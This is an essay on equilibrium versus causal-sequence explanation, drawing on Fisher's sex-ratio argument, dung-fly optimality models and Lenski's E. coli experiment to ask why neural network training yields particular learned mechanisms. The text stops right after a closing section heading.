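# Equilibrium explanation and causal-sequence explanation of what training produces

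## Two ways to explain how something came about

An equilibrium explanation shows that almost any starting point would have led to an outcome, while a causal-sequence explanation traces the steps that actually led to it. Philosophers of biology worked out the difference using one example, the roughly equal numbers of males and females in many animal species. The same choice comes up when someone asks why a trained artificial neural network, a program that people fit to examples instead of writing line by line, does its task by one internal method and not another.

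### Fisher's sex-ratio argument

The argument about males and females is usually named after the geneticist Ronald Fisher, who published it in 1930. But Gardner (2023), in *The rarer-sex effect*, traces the idea to Charles Darwin in 1871, the arithmetic to Karl Düsing in the 1880s, and something close to the modern version to an amateur named John Cobb in 1914.

Suppose one generation of a population contains 20 males and 80 females, who together have 100 offspring. Each offspring has one father and one mother, so the males average 5 offspring each and the females average 1.25. In the previous generation, a mother of two sons and eight daughters, the same mix as the population, could expect 2 × 5 + 8 × 1.25 = 20 grandchildren. A mother of ten sons could expect 50, and a mother of ten daughters could expect 12.5. If a tendency to bear sons is inherited, it will be more common among the grandchildren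 than among the grandmothers, and the proportion of males will rise.

If m males and f females produce N offspring between them, the average male has N/m offspring and the average female has N/f. In the table, N stays at 100 while the ratio of males to females changes.

| Males : females | Offspring per male | Offspring per female | Grandchildren from ten sons | Grandchildren from ten daughters |
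|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 : 80 | 5 | 1.25 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 40 : 60 | 2.5 | 1.67 | 25 | 16.7 |
| 50 : 50 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 70 : 30 | 1.43 | 3.33 | 14.3 | 33.3 |

The advantage of bearing sons shrinks as males become more common, and disappears when there are equal numbers of males and females. A mother of ten then has 20 grandchildren, whatever her mix of sons and daughters. If an accident shifts the population to 70 males and 30 females, mothers who bear more daughters have more grandchildren, and the ratio returns to 1:1. That ratio is therefore a stable equilibrium, meaning that the population returns to it after a disturbance.

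All of this depends on conditions, and it is worth seeing what each of them does.

Mating must be random, which Sober (2000), in *Philosophy of Biology*, defines as each female being as likely to mate with one male as with any other, and vice versa. If mating isn't random, the average N/m may be wrong for a particular mother's sons. Hamilton (1967) analyzed parasitic insects whose young mate only with others reared on the same host. If only one female lays eggs on a host, her sons compete only with one another to mate with her daughters, so she does best with just enough sons to fertilize the daughters. If every female lays ten eggs, a brood of five sons and five daughters gives its mother 50 grandchildren, while a brood of one son and nine daughters gives her 90. The population therefore settles at far more females than males.

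Mothers must also differ in the proportion of sons to daughters they bear, and the difference must be heritable. If every mother has the same tendency, a ratio of 20 males to 80 females stays where it is, even though a mother who bore more sons would have more grandchildren.

Equal numbers follow only if sons and daughters take the same resources to raise. Let c_m and c_f be the resources a mother uses to raise the average son and the average daughter. One unit of resources raises 1/c_m of a son and so yields N/(m·c_m) grandchildren, while a unit used on daughters yields N/(f·c_f). Mothers gain by shifting resources towards the sex with the higher yield until the two yields match, which happens when m·c_m = f·c_f. Fisher therefore concluded that parents' total investment in each sex would become equal. If a daughter takes 50% more resources to raise than a son, the population settles at 60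 males to 40 females. Gardner points out that this result also tacitly assumes that a little extra investment brings the same return on either sex. If better feeding hardly improves a son's chances of mating but makes a daughter much more fertile, the balance moves towards daughters.

Finally, both sexes must be present. A population with no males has no next generation, so its sex ratio cannot recover. This is a stated but harmless exception to the claim that every starting ratio leads to the same final ratio.

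Hamilton found a more harmful exception in the genes themselves. The Y chromosome passes only from father to son, so daughters do nothing to spread a gene on it. He calculated what would happen if a mutant Y made its bearers father only sons. If the mutant starts in one male in a thousand and each mated female has two offspring, it spreads until the expected number of females falls below one, in the fifteenth generation. Under this kind of inheritance, the population goes extinct instead of settling at a 1:1 sex ratio.

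Many other details make no difference, such as the bodily mechanism that determines sex. It also does not matter whether a few males father most of the young, because the calculation uses the average number of young per male, which is N/m however unevenly the young are divided among them.

### The same ratio, told as a history

An imaginary island herd of deer began with 20 males and 80 females and had 50 of each sixty years later. Someone kept a diary of what happened. The founders came from a line that bore mostly daughters. In year 9, two females from a son-bearing line swam across from the mainland, and by year 20 their grandsons had fathered a third of the calves. A storm in year 31 drowned many of that line and set the change back by a decade. Other males from the line made up the loss, and by year 60 the ratio was even. The diary may be entirely true, and it may fully explain how this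 herd reached an even ratio, but a herd on the next island could have reached the same ratio without the two females or the storm.

The diary is a causal-sequence explanation because it traces the actual steps that led to the outcome. Fisher's argument, applied to the same herd, is an equilibrium explanation because it shows that the herd would have reached the outcome from most or all starting points, without identifying the route it took. Sober (1983), in *Equilibrium explanation*, made Fisher's argument the standard example of this form, but such explanations are common. *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* gives the everyday example of coffee that is at a certain temperature because it has stood for hours in an office at that temperature. The explanation doesn't depend on how hot the coffee was when it was poured.

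An equilibrium explanation of a particular case combines a model with the claim that the case meets the model's conditions. The first chapter of Sober's textbook, *What Is Evolutionary Theory?*, treats Fisher's model as an if/then statement, on a par with a law of physics. Any population, anywhere, that meets the conditions will evolve a 1:1 sex ratio. Whether a given herd meets them is a separate question of fact that has to be settled by observation. Hamilton's wasps don't meet them, so the model gives the wrong sex ratio for the wasps even though the if/then statement is true.

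Explaining a real record can require both forms. In 1710 John Arbuthnot, physician to Queen Anne, published 82 years of London christening figures, with more boys than girls in every year. Sober's *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern* recounts how later readers interpreted them. The mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli showed that a constant chance of 18 in 35 that a baby is a boy, a little over 51 percent, fits the figures far better than an even chance does. Fisher's argument explains that small, steady excess. More boys than girls die while their parents are still feeding them, so the average boy takes fewer of his parents' resources, and an equal division of resources between the sexes goes with a surplus of boys at birth. Fisher's argument doesn't explain why christenings fell from about 10,000 a year before 1642 to about 6,000 in the 1650s, or why the most lopsided ratios come in 1659–61,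 around the restoration of the monarchy. The historian of statistics Anders Hald took these patterns as a sign that politics had affected who got into the registers, and explaining that requires a history of London. The christening figures can't show how the human sex ratio came to be nearly even, since they begin long after it had settled.

### What happens when a network is trained

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that turns an input, such as a picture or a line of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. A small research network has thousands of them and a large language model has billions. Before training starts, a program sets the weights to random values, a step called initialization, and at this stage the outputs are useless.

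Training needs a score. The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones on a set of examples; lower is better. Gradient descent is the usual procedure for bringing it down. At each step the training program takes a small batch of examples and works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss on that batch, and how steeply. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

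w(t+1) = w(t) − η · ∇L(w(t), B(t))

Here w(t) is all the weights at step t, B(t) is the batch of examples at that step, ∇L is the list of slopes, one per weight, and η is the step size. If a weight is 0.50, its slope is 2, and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. The program repeats this update thousands or millions of times.

The data order is the sequence in which the batches arrive. Like the initial weights, it is normally random, and a computer generates its random numbers with a formula that starts from one chosen number, the seed. In most set-ups, changing the seed changes both the initial weights and the data order. Training again with the same seed should in principle give exactly the same result, although small differences in how the hardware rounds and adds can prevent this. A run is one training of a network from start to finish. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights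 saved during a run. A researcher can use it to inspect the network as it was at that point or to restart training from there.

A training run produces a set of weights, and the learned mechanism is the internal computation by which those weights produce behaviour. Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. For example, two networks may both give the right sum for every pair of numbers in their training examples, one because its weights amount to a stored table of answers and the other because its weights amount to a procedure for adding digits and carrying. Training, rather than a programmer, determined which mechanism each network has, and it is fair to ask why it produced that one.

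Each part of the sex-ratio case has a counterpart in training. The starting point is the initial weights, which correspond to the herd's initial sex ratio. The process is gradient descent, which corresponds to natural selection over the generations. The end state is the trained network, described at a stated grain, which is the level of detail chosen for deciding whether two results count as the same. The exact weights are a very fine grain, the learned mechanism is a coarser one, and outward behaviour is coarser still.

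Chance also affects training after initialization. Two runs with identical initial weights may get different batches at the first step. They then compute different slopes and move to different places, and these differences can grow or die away. Some training methods add more randomness, for instance by switching off a random part of the network at each step. The data order can affect a run in the way the storm in year 31 affected the herd. So the initial weights may not determine the end state, and an explanation that covers only those weights may leave out the event that mattered.

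The parallel is also incomplete. Fisher's conditions imply that the herd moves towards one particular ratio. Gradient descent moves a network towards lower loss, but very many settings of the weights can have nearly the same low loss, and they may contain different mechanisms, as with the table and the carrying procedure. An equilibrium explanation of why a network contains a particular mechanism therefore requires showing that most starting points lead to that mechanism, not just that training lowers the loss.

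### Basins and their shares

A ball on a hilly track can show precisely what "most starting points" means. Suppose the track is ten metres long, with a valley near each end and a ridge seven metres from the left end. A ball released on either side of the ridge rolls into the valley on that side. The basin of an end state is the set of starting points from which the process reaches it, so the basin of the left valley is the first seven of the ten metres.

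The basin share of an end state is the probability that a starting point drawn in the usual way leads to it. If someone drops the ball at a spot chosen uniformly at random along the track, the left valley has a basin share of 70 percent. If they only drop it between the six-metre mark and the far end, it rolls left one time in four, even though the track is the same. A basin share therefore depends on both the landscape and how starting points are chosen. For networks, programmers draw the initial weights using a recipe, and a different recipe can change the shares even if the task and the data stay the same.

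If gusts of wind make the outcome a coin toss for any ball released within half a metre of the ridge, the left valley gets every ball from the first 6.5 metres and half of those from the next metre, which is still 70 percent. But for one drop in ten, the release point no longer determines where the ball ends up. Random batch order can have the same effect on a training run, so a basin share for a network has to average over the later randomness as well as the initial weights. Two end states can have equal shares even if one is determined at initialization and the other depends on events halfway through training.

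One can survey the track a ball rolls on, but nobody can map the basins in the landscape of a network with a million weights, which has a million directions. Researchers can instead train the same network many times with different seeds and count how often each end state turns up. This gives an estimate of each basin's share, which is imprecise when there are few runs. If all twenty of twenty runs end in the same mechanism, its basin share could still be as low as about 86 percent, since a mechanism with that share would produce the same result roughly one time in twenty.

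Suppose nineteen in twenty training runs produce the same learned mechanism, and someone asks why a particular network has it. It may be enough to show what in the task and the training recipe leads nearly every run to that mechanism, or the answer may still need to include the steps this network took. If only one run in twenty produces the mechanism, it is hard to see what could explain its presence other than the history of that run.

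## The case for equilibrium explanation

If nineteen in twenty training runs end in the same mechanism, perhaps we can explain why a particular network has it without knowing that network's history. Sober gives the best-known argument that an explanation can leave out the history, and it conflicts with a widely held view. The philosopher David Lewis held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. Wesley Salmon, another philosopher, took this to mean describing some of the processes that actually brought the event about. Sober's example challenges two claims that Pendergraft, in *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation*, finds in this view: that every explanation of an event must specify some of its actual causes, and that explanations improve as they supply more information about causes.

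### A population with two traits

In the example, as Pendergraft sets it out, every individual has either trait A or trait B, and the rarer trait has the advantage. Two lines on a graph give the expected number of offspring for each trait at every possible mix, and the lines cross at one point. Some made-up numbers show what follows. Let p be the proportion of the population with trait A, and suppose that

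offspring per A individual = 3 − 2p

offspring per B individual = 1 + 2p

Suppose also that offspring inherit their parent's trait and that each generation replaces the last. If 10% of the population has trait A, those individuals average 2.8 offspring and the others average 1.2. Trait A's share of the next generation is then 0.28 / (0.28 + 1.08), or about 21%.

| Share of A at the start | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
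|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 32% | 41% | 45% | 48% |
| 80% | 68% | 60% | 55% | 53% | 51% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two traits do equally well at 50%, which is a stable equilibrium, like the 1:1 sex ratio. The bottom row of the table shows what Sober calls an absorbing state. With no A parents there are no A offspring, and the model includes no mutation that could bring the trait back. Likewise, a population with no B individuals can't regain B.

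Swapping the two formulas gives the more common trait the advantage and makes the 50% mix an unstable equilibrium. A population at exactly 50% still stays there, but one at 49% trait A loses that trait altogether, and one at 51% loses trait B.

In the original population, the 50% mix is a global equilibrium, because every starting point leads to it except the two absorbing states. In the swapped population, "everyone has B" is a local equilibrium, because a population reaches it only if A starts below 50%. Someone explaining why the swapped population is all B therefore has to mention that A began in the minority, but doesn't have to know whether it began at 12% or 43%.

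Sober treats this as a matter of degree. The narrower the range of starting points that lead to an outcome, the more an explanation has to specify about where the process began. If only one starting point leads to the outcome, the explanation has to give it exactly. At the other, global end of the scale, it only has to say that the population didn't start in an absorbing state. Sober thought that one can then explain an outcome while knowing very little about the starting point and the forces that actually produced it.

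### Explaining without identifying the cause

Suppose an ecologist finds trait A in 50% of the original population and has no records of the population's past. She can use the model to derive a long list of possible histories, such as trait A rising from 10% or falling from 80%, but she can't tell which one is true. Sober argued that such a list may not identify the cause. A detective who proves that either the butler, the cook or the gardener committed a murder has not identified the murderer. Yet the ecologist can explain why half of the population has trait A, so some explanations don't identify the cause of what they explain.

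The argument allows that the 50% mix had a cause. Suárez and Deulofeu (2019), in *Equilibrium Explanation as Structural Non-Mechanistic Explanations*, quote Sober as holding that an event's cause can be statistically irrelevant to its explanation. If the population started at 10%, that start and the generations after it caused the present mix. But the ecologist should expect 50% whether the population started at 10% or 80%, so learning the actual starting figure wouldn't make the present mix any less surprising.

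Most of Sober's critics accept that the ecologist has explained the mix. They question his narrow view of causal information, which requires describing an earlier state of the population and the forces that moved it from that state. The first question, though, is why anyone would prefer an equilibrium explanation when a history is available.

### Why leave the history out

One reason is that a history usually doesn't reveal which of its details mattered. *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* compares a short explanation of why a cup of coffee is at office temperature with a long one. In the long one, eight ounces of coffee at 170 degrees Fahrenheit were brought into a 70-degree office four hours ago and lost heat at a certain rate through evaporation, conduction, convection and radiation. Both may be true, but a reader can't tell from the long one alone that a glass of cold tea would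 also have ended up at 70 degrees. The paper concludes that a good explanation needs to identify what the outcome depends on and how widely that dependence holds. Histories often leave out the second.

This information can have practical value. Pendergraft takes an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, who asked why a fox ate a particular rabbit. A full history would identify the fox and the time of day. But where there are many foxes, another one would probably have eaten the rabbit if the first had not. Another rabbit trying to stay alive, or a person trying to protect the rabbits, would do better to know the number of foxes than the details of that history.

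A second reason is that some questions are about many cases at once. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, points out that Fisher was asking why the sex ratio is so often 1:1 across species with very different pasts. Separate histories of these species would show how each reached 1:1, but not why so many different routes ended there. Likewise, the training histories of individual networks wouldn't explain why networks trained on a certain task usually contain a certain mechanism.

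Finally, we can give an equilibrium explanation even when the history is lost or too complicated to reconstruct. For example, we have no record of our distant ancestors' sex ratios and can't trace every molecular collision in a container of gas. A critic could reply that equilibrium explanations are therefore a stopgap. According to *Optimality Explanations*, critics such as the biologist Richard Lewontin take a similar view of optimality models, which explain a trait by showing that it is the best one available. They think these models are useful while biologists know little about the genetics, but that biologists should phase them out as they learn more.

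The coffee case is a good answer to this, because the full history is available there and still doesn't replace the short explanation. But the critics are right that more detail can overturn an equilibrium explanation. For example, Fisher's argument for a 1:1 sex ratio leaves out a genetic detail, Hamilton's Y chromosome, which drives a population to extinction instead of to that ratio.

Equilibrium explanations are not better for every purpose, however. In a later paper that Pendergraft quotes, Sober denied that more abstract explanations are better in any absolute sense, and Rice agrees that the choice between generality and detail depends on what one wants to know. Fisher's argument, for example, doesn't explain why the island herd took sixty years to reach an even ratio.

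### Why it isn't enough to show that an outcome is best

Showing that an outcome is the best one available is not enough to explain it, and Rice uses a study of dung flies to show what else is needed. The biologist G. A. Parker wanted to know why male dung flies copulate for 36 minutes on average. Females mate with several males, and Parker found that when two males mate with a female, the second fertilizes about 80% of her eggs. A male therefore guards the female after mating before he looks for another. Searching and guarding together take 156 minutes on average, so a full cycle takes 156 + c minutes, where c is the time spent copulating.

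A longer copulation fertilizes more eggs, but each extra minute adds less than the one before. If g(c) is the number of eggs that a male fertilizes in c minutes, he fertilizes

g(c) / (156 + c)

eggs per minute over the whole cycle. Stopping early wastes the long search, and going on too long delays the next one. Using the curve that he measured, Parker calculated that the best value of c is 41 minutes, fairly close to the 36 he observed.

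So far this shows only that 41 minutes would be good for a fly. Rice argues that explaining why flies actually copulate for about that long also requires assumptions about why the population should be expected to reach that time. Males that fertilize more eggs per minute must leave more descendants, their offspring must inherit their copulation times, and chance must not outweigh the advantage. If flies did not inherit their copulation times, 41 minutes would still be the best time, but selection could not move the population towards it. An explanation of a trained network can have the same gap, because showing that a mechanism gives a very low loss does not show that gradient descent will reach it.

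### Are equilibrium explanations causal?

Philosophers disagree about whether explanations like Fisher's and Parker's are causal. If they are, they must give some information about what one could change to get a different outcome; otherwise, it may be enough to show that the case has a certain mathematical structure.

The philosopher James Woodward thinks equilibrium explanations are causal. On his view, an explanation shows how an outcome would change if someone intervened on one factor from outside. Suppose someone gives every A individual in the two-trait population an extra 0.4 offspring, perhaps by feeding it. The formula for A becomes 3.4 − 2p, the lines now cross where p = 0.6, and the population settles at 60% A instead of 50%. Changing A's starting share from 10% to 80% doesn't move the equilibrium. So the equilibrium explanation leaves out the starting mix and cites only the factor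 that affects where the population settles.

*Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* reports how the philosopher Jaakko Kuorikoski developed this idea. He accepts that an equilibrium explanation links a property of the whole system, such as the mix at which it settles, to the features that give the system that property, rather than linking an earlier event to a later one. One can intervene on those features, and for Woodward that is enough to make the dependence causal.

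Suárez and Deulofeu deny that such interventions tell us anything. Their example is a model by Martin Blaser and Denise Kirschner of how some bacteria live in human beings for a lifetime. Such persistence is puzzling because a strain that grew faster at its host's expense should take over, and so should an invader. For the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, the model's five equations track the bacteria living in mucus, the bacteria attached to the tissue underneath, the nutrients that inflammation releases, the molecules that the bacteria produce, and the host's response. Blaser and Kirschner argue that the bacteria and the host have reached a balance in which neither gains by changing its behaviour alone. A strain that grew too fast would damage the tissue and make the host less likely to survive, so the strain would have fewer chances to spread. There are similar balances among cells, within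 tissues and across the host population, and each helps to restore the others.

Suárez and Deulofeu argue that no intervention could show that the persistence of the bacteria depends on this balance. Removing the balance would turn the system into a different one, and we would learn only that the association wouldn't last without a balance to make it last, which is hardly informative. If someone intervened at just one level, the other levels would cancel the effect. They conclude that the mathematical structure explains the persistence. They compare the case to two ice cream sellers who both end up in the middle of a beach, where neither can gain customers by moving alone. They argue that how the sellers think and decide is irrelevant to why they are there.

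This argument works only if a system becomes a different system as soon as its equilibrium changes, and that seems too strict. Turning up the heating changes the temperature at which the coffee settles, but it is still the same office. The bacterial model also contains quantities that one could change. It measures how well a microbe spreads by

R₀ = BN / (x + b + v)

where BN is the rate of transmission, x is the rate at which the microbe kills hosts, b is the rate at which hosts die of other causes, and v is the rate at which they recover. The microbe keeps spreading if R₀ is above 1. Suppose that BN is 0.6 and the three rates in the denominator add up to 0.5, which makes R₀ 1.2. If a mutation raises x by 0.2, R₀ drops to about 0.86 and the microbe dies out. That is informative, because it shows one reason why microbes that persist tend not to kill their hosts quickly.

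If other levels do cancel an intervention, that is informative too, because it shows that the outcome doesn't depend on what changed. Suárez and Deulofeu allow that causal stories can help explain why a particular species of bacterium persists. Their claim is about why, in general, such associations persist at all. They are right that the general answer shouldn't include the biochemistry of one species, but it doesn't follow that it should include no causal facts.

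### Less detail about the start, but not about the forces

Michael Strevens, another defender of causal explanation, has a different reply to Sober. A ball released anywhere on the lip of a basin comes to rest at the bottom. According to Pendergraft, Strevens holds that an explanation of this describes the ball's actual path, but so abstractly that the description also fits every other path to the bottom. On this view, the ecologist's list of histories does carry causal information, because it places the actual history within a certain class.

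Rice objects that this can't be what gives the explanation its force, because then adding that the ball started on the north side would improve the explanation, and it doesn't. But Strevens thinks explanations should leave out whatever makes no difference to the outcome, and the side the ball started on makes no difference. So his view doesn't imply that every extra fact about the actual path improves the explanation.

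Rice and Strevens still disagree about whether an explanation should describe how the underlying mechanism works. Rice quotes Strevens as saying that a model is only a partial explanation if it treats a mechanism as a black box, specifying what the mechanism does but not how. Rice thinks that for a question about many species, adding those details would make the explanation worse, because the species have different mechanisms and a model of one wouldn't apply to the rest. Rice seems to be right about the general question. Fisher's argument needs the tendency to bear sons to be heritable, but describing how the genes work in deer wouldn't make the argument more general.

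Pendergraft gives the clearest account of how much an equilibrium explanation can leave out. He points out that Sober's scale does not separate ignorance of where a process began from ignorance of the forces that acted on it, although the two can vary independently. In the two-trait population, an explanation can omit the starting mix but give the exact number of offspring for each trait. It can also give less information about the forces, for instance only that the rarer trait has the advantage. That information still explains why the population settles at 50%, but no longer implies how quickly this happens.

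At the limit, the explanation would include no information about the forces at all. It would be that the population started within a certain range and that populations which start there somehow end up at 50%. Pendergraft compares this to Woodward's remark about gases. Someone who explains the state of a gas by saying that its molecules collide according to Newton's laws, and that the collisions somehow produce it, has given a "trivial, non-serious explanation".

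Pendergraft concludes that every explanation of an event must provide information about the causal factors that influenced whether it happened, but need not trace what actually happened. This also answers the argument about lists. He can accept that a list of possible histories doesn't identify a cause, because the causal information is in the facts about selection from which the ecologist derived the list. He adds that Sober has acknowledged in correspondence that the 1983 paper points towards a causal reading of this kind.

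### Can a false description of the forces explain?

Rice's further objection applies even if one asks only for information about the forces, because optimality models usually get the forces wrong. They assume that the population is infinite, so that chance has no effect, that offspring inherit their parents' traits perfectly, and that the environment never changes. They replace messy relationships with smooth curves and compare strategies that perhaps no animal in the population ever used. Some of these assumptions concern important factors. For example, no trait could have evolved without some process of inheritance, yet a model can misdescribe that process and still explain the trait. Rice infers that such models don't explain by representing causes accurately.

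The facts about the models are right, but the inference is doubtful. Assuming perfect inheritance overstates how closely offspring resemble their parents, but they do resemble them, and the explanation depends on that resemblance, since a population with no inheritance would not evolve towards the equilibrium. Similarly, the sex ratio in a real herd of a hundred deer will vary a little around 1:1 by chance, so a model with an infinite population explains why the ratio is near 1:1 but not why it is 48 to 52 this year. *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* allows for this by letting explanations cite patterns that hold only approximately and have exceptions.

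Rice also requires an optimality model to represent the important constraints and tradeoffs accurately, and to make accurate assumptions about why the system would reach the optimum. But those constraints and tradeoffs could be changed. If female dung flies became harder to find, the 156 minutes would go up, and so would the optimal copulation time. Woodward would count this dependence as causal information, even if Rice would not.

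Skow (2017), in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, defends the causal view in another way. He thinks that the reasons why an event happened are simply its causes, and that apparent exceptions come from confusing the question of why the event happened with the question of why something is a reason it happened. A fact can answer the second question without answering the first. Suppose Jill throws a rock at a window and Joan puts out her mitt and catches it. Jill's throw explains why Joan's putting out her mitt is a reason the window is intact, but nobody would say that the window is intact because Jill threw a rock at it.

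Skow applies this to Fisher. In his view, the reason the human sex ratio is now about 1:1 is that the population was never all male or all female. That is a cause, and it fits the outcome better than the exact ratio in the year 1000 would. Fisher's argument shows that any ratio between those extremes would have led to 1:1. The argument explains why the absence of extremes is a reason for the current ratio, but it isn't itself one of the reasons.

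If so, why did everyone think Fisher had answered the question? Skow replies that a good response to a question can contain more than its answer. If Sally asks whether Caleb is coming to the party, "He's sick" is a good response, although the answer is "no". Nobody would believe that the sex ratio is even because it was never extreme unless they were told why that matters, so a good response has to include Fisher's argument.

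Skow's weak point is that he gives no direct argument for excluding general facts, such as laws of nature, from the reasons why an event happened. He admits this, and asks his opponents why they would include them. Someone who thinks Fisher's conditionals are obviously part of why the ratio is 1:1 won't be persuaded. But this matters little here, because Skow and Sober disagree about what to call Fisher's argument but agree that a good response to the question has to contain it.

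### What an explanation of a learned mechanism needs

An equilibrium explanation has to begin by describing the end state at the right level of detail. For the network that adds by carrying digits instead of using a stored table of answers, the end state to explain is that it carries. Listing the exact weights would be too specific, because they will differ in every run, and saying that the network adds correctly would be too general, because that is also true of a network with a table.

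The explanation must also specify the range of starting points from which training leads to carrying, including how the initial weights are drawn and any limits on the order of the data. It should also state the exceptions. In many networks, one exception is a start with every weight at exactly zero, which is like a population with no males, because nearly all the slopes are zero and training can't build any mechanism from there. If carrying emerges only when the initial weights are small, it is a local equilibrium, and the explanation must state that condition.

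The equilibrium explanation must also identify the features that drive runs from those starting points to carrying. These can belong to the data, the training rule, or the architecture, which is the arrangement of the network's arithmetic and the number of weights in it. Perhaps the examples included ten thousand different sums and the network had too few weights to store them all. One can test this claim by intervening. If someone cuts the examples to fifty sums, which the network could easily store, tables should start to appear. If every run still ends in carrying, something else must have been driving the runs to it.

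Even if the claim about storage is true, it shows only that carrying can give a low loss in this network and a table can't. This is like showing that 41 minutes is best for a dung fly. We still need to show that gradient descent gets from the usual starting points to carrying, and doesn't stall somewhere with a high loss and no working method.

Repeating the training is not a substitute for this. Suppose a researcher trains the network with twenty seeds and nineteen of the runs end in carrying. That is good evidence about the range of starting points, and makes it unlikely that the original network carries because of a peculiarity of its seed. But the count alone contains no information about the forces, just as the explanation that populations somehow end up at 50% contains none. The researcher couldn't tell from it whether a network twice the size would also carry.

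People sometimes explain a mechanism by saying that training found it. This doesn't specify an end state, since they could say the same of a network with a table. It doesn't specify a range of starting points either, since it would be just as true if only one run in twenty had ended this way. Nor does it identify anything in the data, architecture or training rule that favours carrying.

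## The case for tracing the actual sequence

An explanation can leave out the history only if most histories would have led to the same outcome, and many outcomes depend on the particular history. The philosopher Kim Sterelny gives the example of a navy that loses a battle because its admiral has a stroke at the crucial moment. Even a careful comparison of the two fleets on the eve of the battle would not have revealed the cause of the defeat.

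### Robust processes and actual sequences

Building on work by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, Sterelny distinguishes two kinds of explanation, which Farrell (2024) describes in *Causal properties of narrative explanations tell us what they are*. A robust-process explanation shows that an outcome would have happened even if earlier events had been somewhat different. An actual-sequence explanation gives the detailed chain of events that produced the outcome. Fisher's argument is a robust-process explanation of an even sex ratio, and the diary of the island herd is an actual-sequence explanation of one.

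Sterelny thinks the First World War has a robust-process explanation. So many conditions favoured war in 1914 that some other event would have set it off if Franz Ferdinand had survived. We learn from this that protecting him would only have delayed the war, which we couldn't learn from an account of the assassination alone. But only the sequence of events explains why the war began that summer and not two years later. Historians may disagree with Sterelny about this war, but the two kinds of explanation would still give different information.

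Farrell points out that an outcome can be almost certain without any robust process behind it. Suppose a cat starts to push a vase off a table just as someone bumps into the table and an earthquake shakes the house. The vase would still have fallen if any one of these causes had been absent, but no single process explains why. Similarly, if nineteen in twenty training runs end in the same mechanism, they may have reached it for unrelated reasons, in which case no single equilibrium explanation would account for why so many runs end there.

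### What makes a story an explanation

A record of events in date order isn't yet an explanation. A log of the loss at every training step, for example, explains nothing by itself. Some philosophers think a narrative explains its ending because its events form a coherent whole about one subject, such as a species. Farrell replies that every scientific hypothesis has to be coherent. Coherence makes a story worth considering but gives little reason to believe it, so she looks instead at how the events cause one another.

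The philosopher John Beatty thinks a history is worth narrating when it contains forks, points where things could just as well have gone another way. In the strong version of his view, nothing that happened before a fork settled which way history would go. Farrell objects that scientists tell such stories without believing that any event is undetermined in this sense. Under the strong version, training runs would also have no forks, because the seed fixes every step in principle.

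Farrell's own account relies on unstable causes, which lead to their effects only under a few background conditions. She argues that we need a narrative when the first relevant cause in a particular event's history is unstable in this way. The narrative fills in the steps between that cause and the event.

Her example is Sarah Blaffer Hrdy's account of why humans, unlike other apes, evolved such cooperative and talkative minds. It begins with the last common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos. That ancestor's mind helped cause ours but explains little on its own, because it also led to the minds of chimpanzees and bonobos. Hrdy adds that a change in the environment led our ancestors to raise their young cooperatively. Children could then take longer to develop, which allowed larger brains, and natural selection could shape those brains in new ways.

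Each added event should make the outcome more probable, given the events before it. We also need evidence that the events happened and that each caused the next. Hrdy's story could fail any of these tests. Farrell reports that other researchers accept cooperative child-rearing as an important step, but that some think other factors mattered as much or more.

By the same tests, the herd's diary explains the timing of the even ratio better than the ratio itself. If the herd already had some heritable variation, the arrival of the two females who swam across made an even ratio by year 60 much more likely but barely changed the herd's chance of eventually reaching one.

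### Replaying the evolution of bacteria

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the tape of life to see whether the same living world would evolve again, but he thought nobody could do it. According to *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018), biologists have since run many small-scale replays. One of the best known is Richard Lenski's experiment, which began in 1988 with twelve identical populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*.

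The bacteria live on a limited supply of glucose in a liquid that also contains citrate. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, and biologists treat this as a defining feature of the species. Shortly before generation 31,500, however, some cells in one of the twelve populations gained a weak ability to use citrate. Cells that used it well became common after generation 33,000, and the population grew several-fold.

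Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, considered two explanations for the long wait. Citrate use might have needed only one mutation, so rare that it had happened once in twelve populations, or it might have depended on earlier mutations that had built up in this population. The laboratory had frozen living samples as the population evolved, so it could restart evolution from different points. If citrate use needed only the one rare mutation, the original bacteria should be as likely to evolve it as their descendants. If earlier mutations mattered, later samples should evolve it more often.

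In his dissertation, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, Blount (2011) found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain or among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 samples taken in the first 15,000 generations. Zero cases in 9 trillion cells suggests a rate below about one in 3 trillion. Bacteria from later samples evolved citrate use significantly more often, although still very rarely.

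The replays therefore support the second explanation. *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* distinguishes two meanings of historical contingency: that the same state can lead to different outcomes, and that an outcome depends on the state before it. The twelve populations show contingency in the first sense, but the one population that evolved citrate use might have had a lucky rare mutation. Only the replays show that citrate use depended on what had happened earlier in that population.

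Someone who studied only how the finished mechanism works could easily miss this dependence. The bacteria had always carried a gene for bringing citrate into the cell, but it was inactive when oxygen was present. A mutation copied the gene to a place where it was active. This gave the bacteria a weak ability to use citrate, which later mutations strengthened. According to *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, strains engineered with just this mutation and one other can use citrate fully. Yet evolution apparently couldn't take that two-step route without earlier mutations.

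Biologists haven't fully identified those earlier steps. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, report that after 30 years only one of the twelve populations had evolved citrate use, and that it was unclear why this had taken so long.

Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, think the experiment gives a misleading impression of how contingent citrate use is. Their group obtained citrate users by selecting for them directly, and found mutations equivalent to those in Lenski's population. This doesn't undermine the replays, which compared earlier and later bacteria from the same population, but it does show that an outcome can need a long history under one set of conditions and little history under another, just as a different training recipe can change a mechanism's basin share.

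### The same argument about networks

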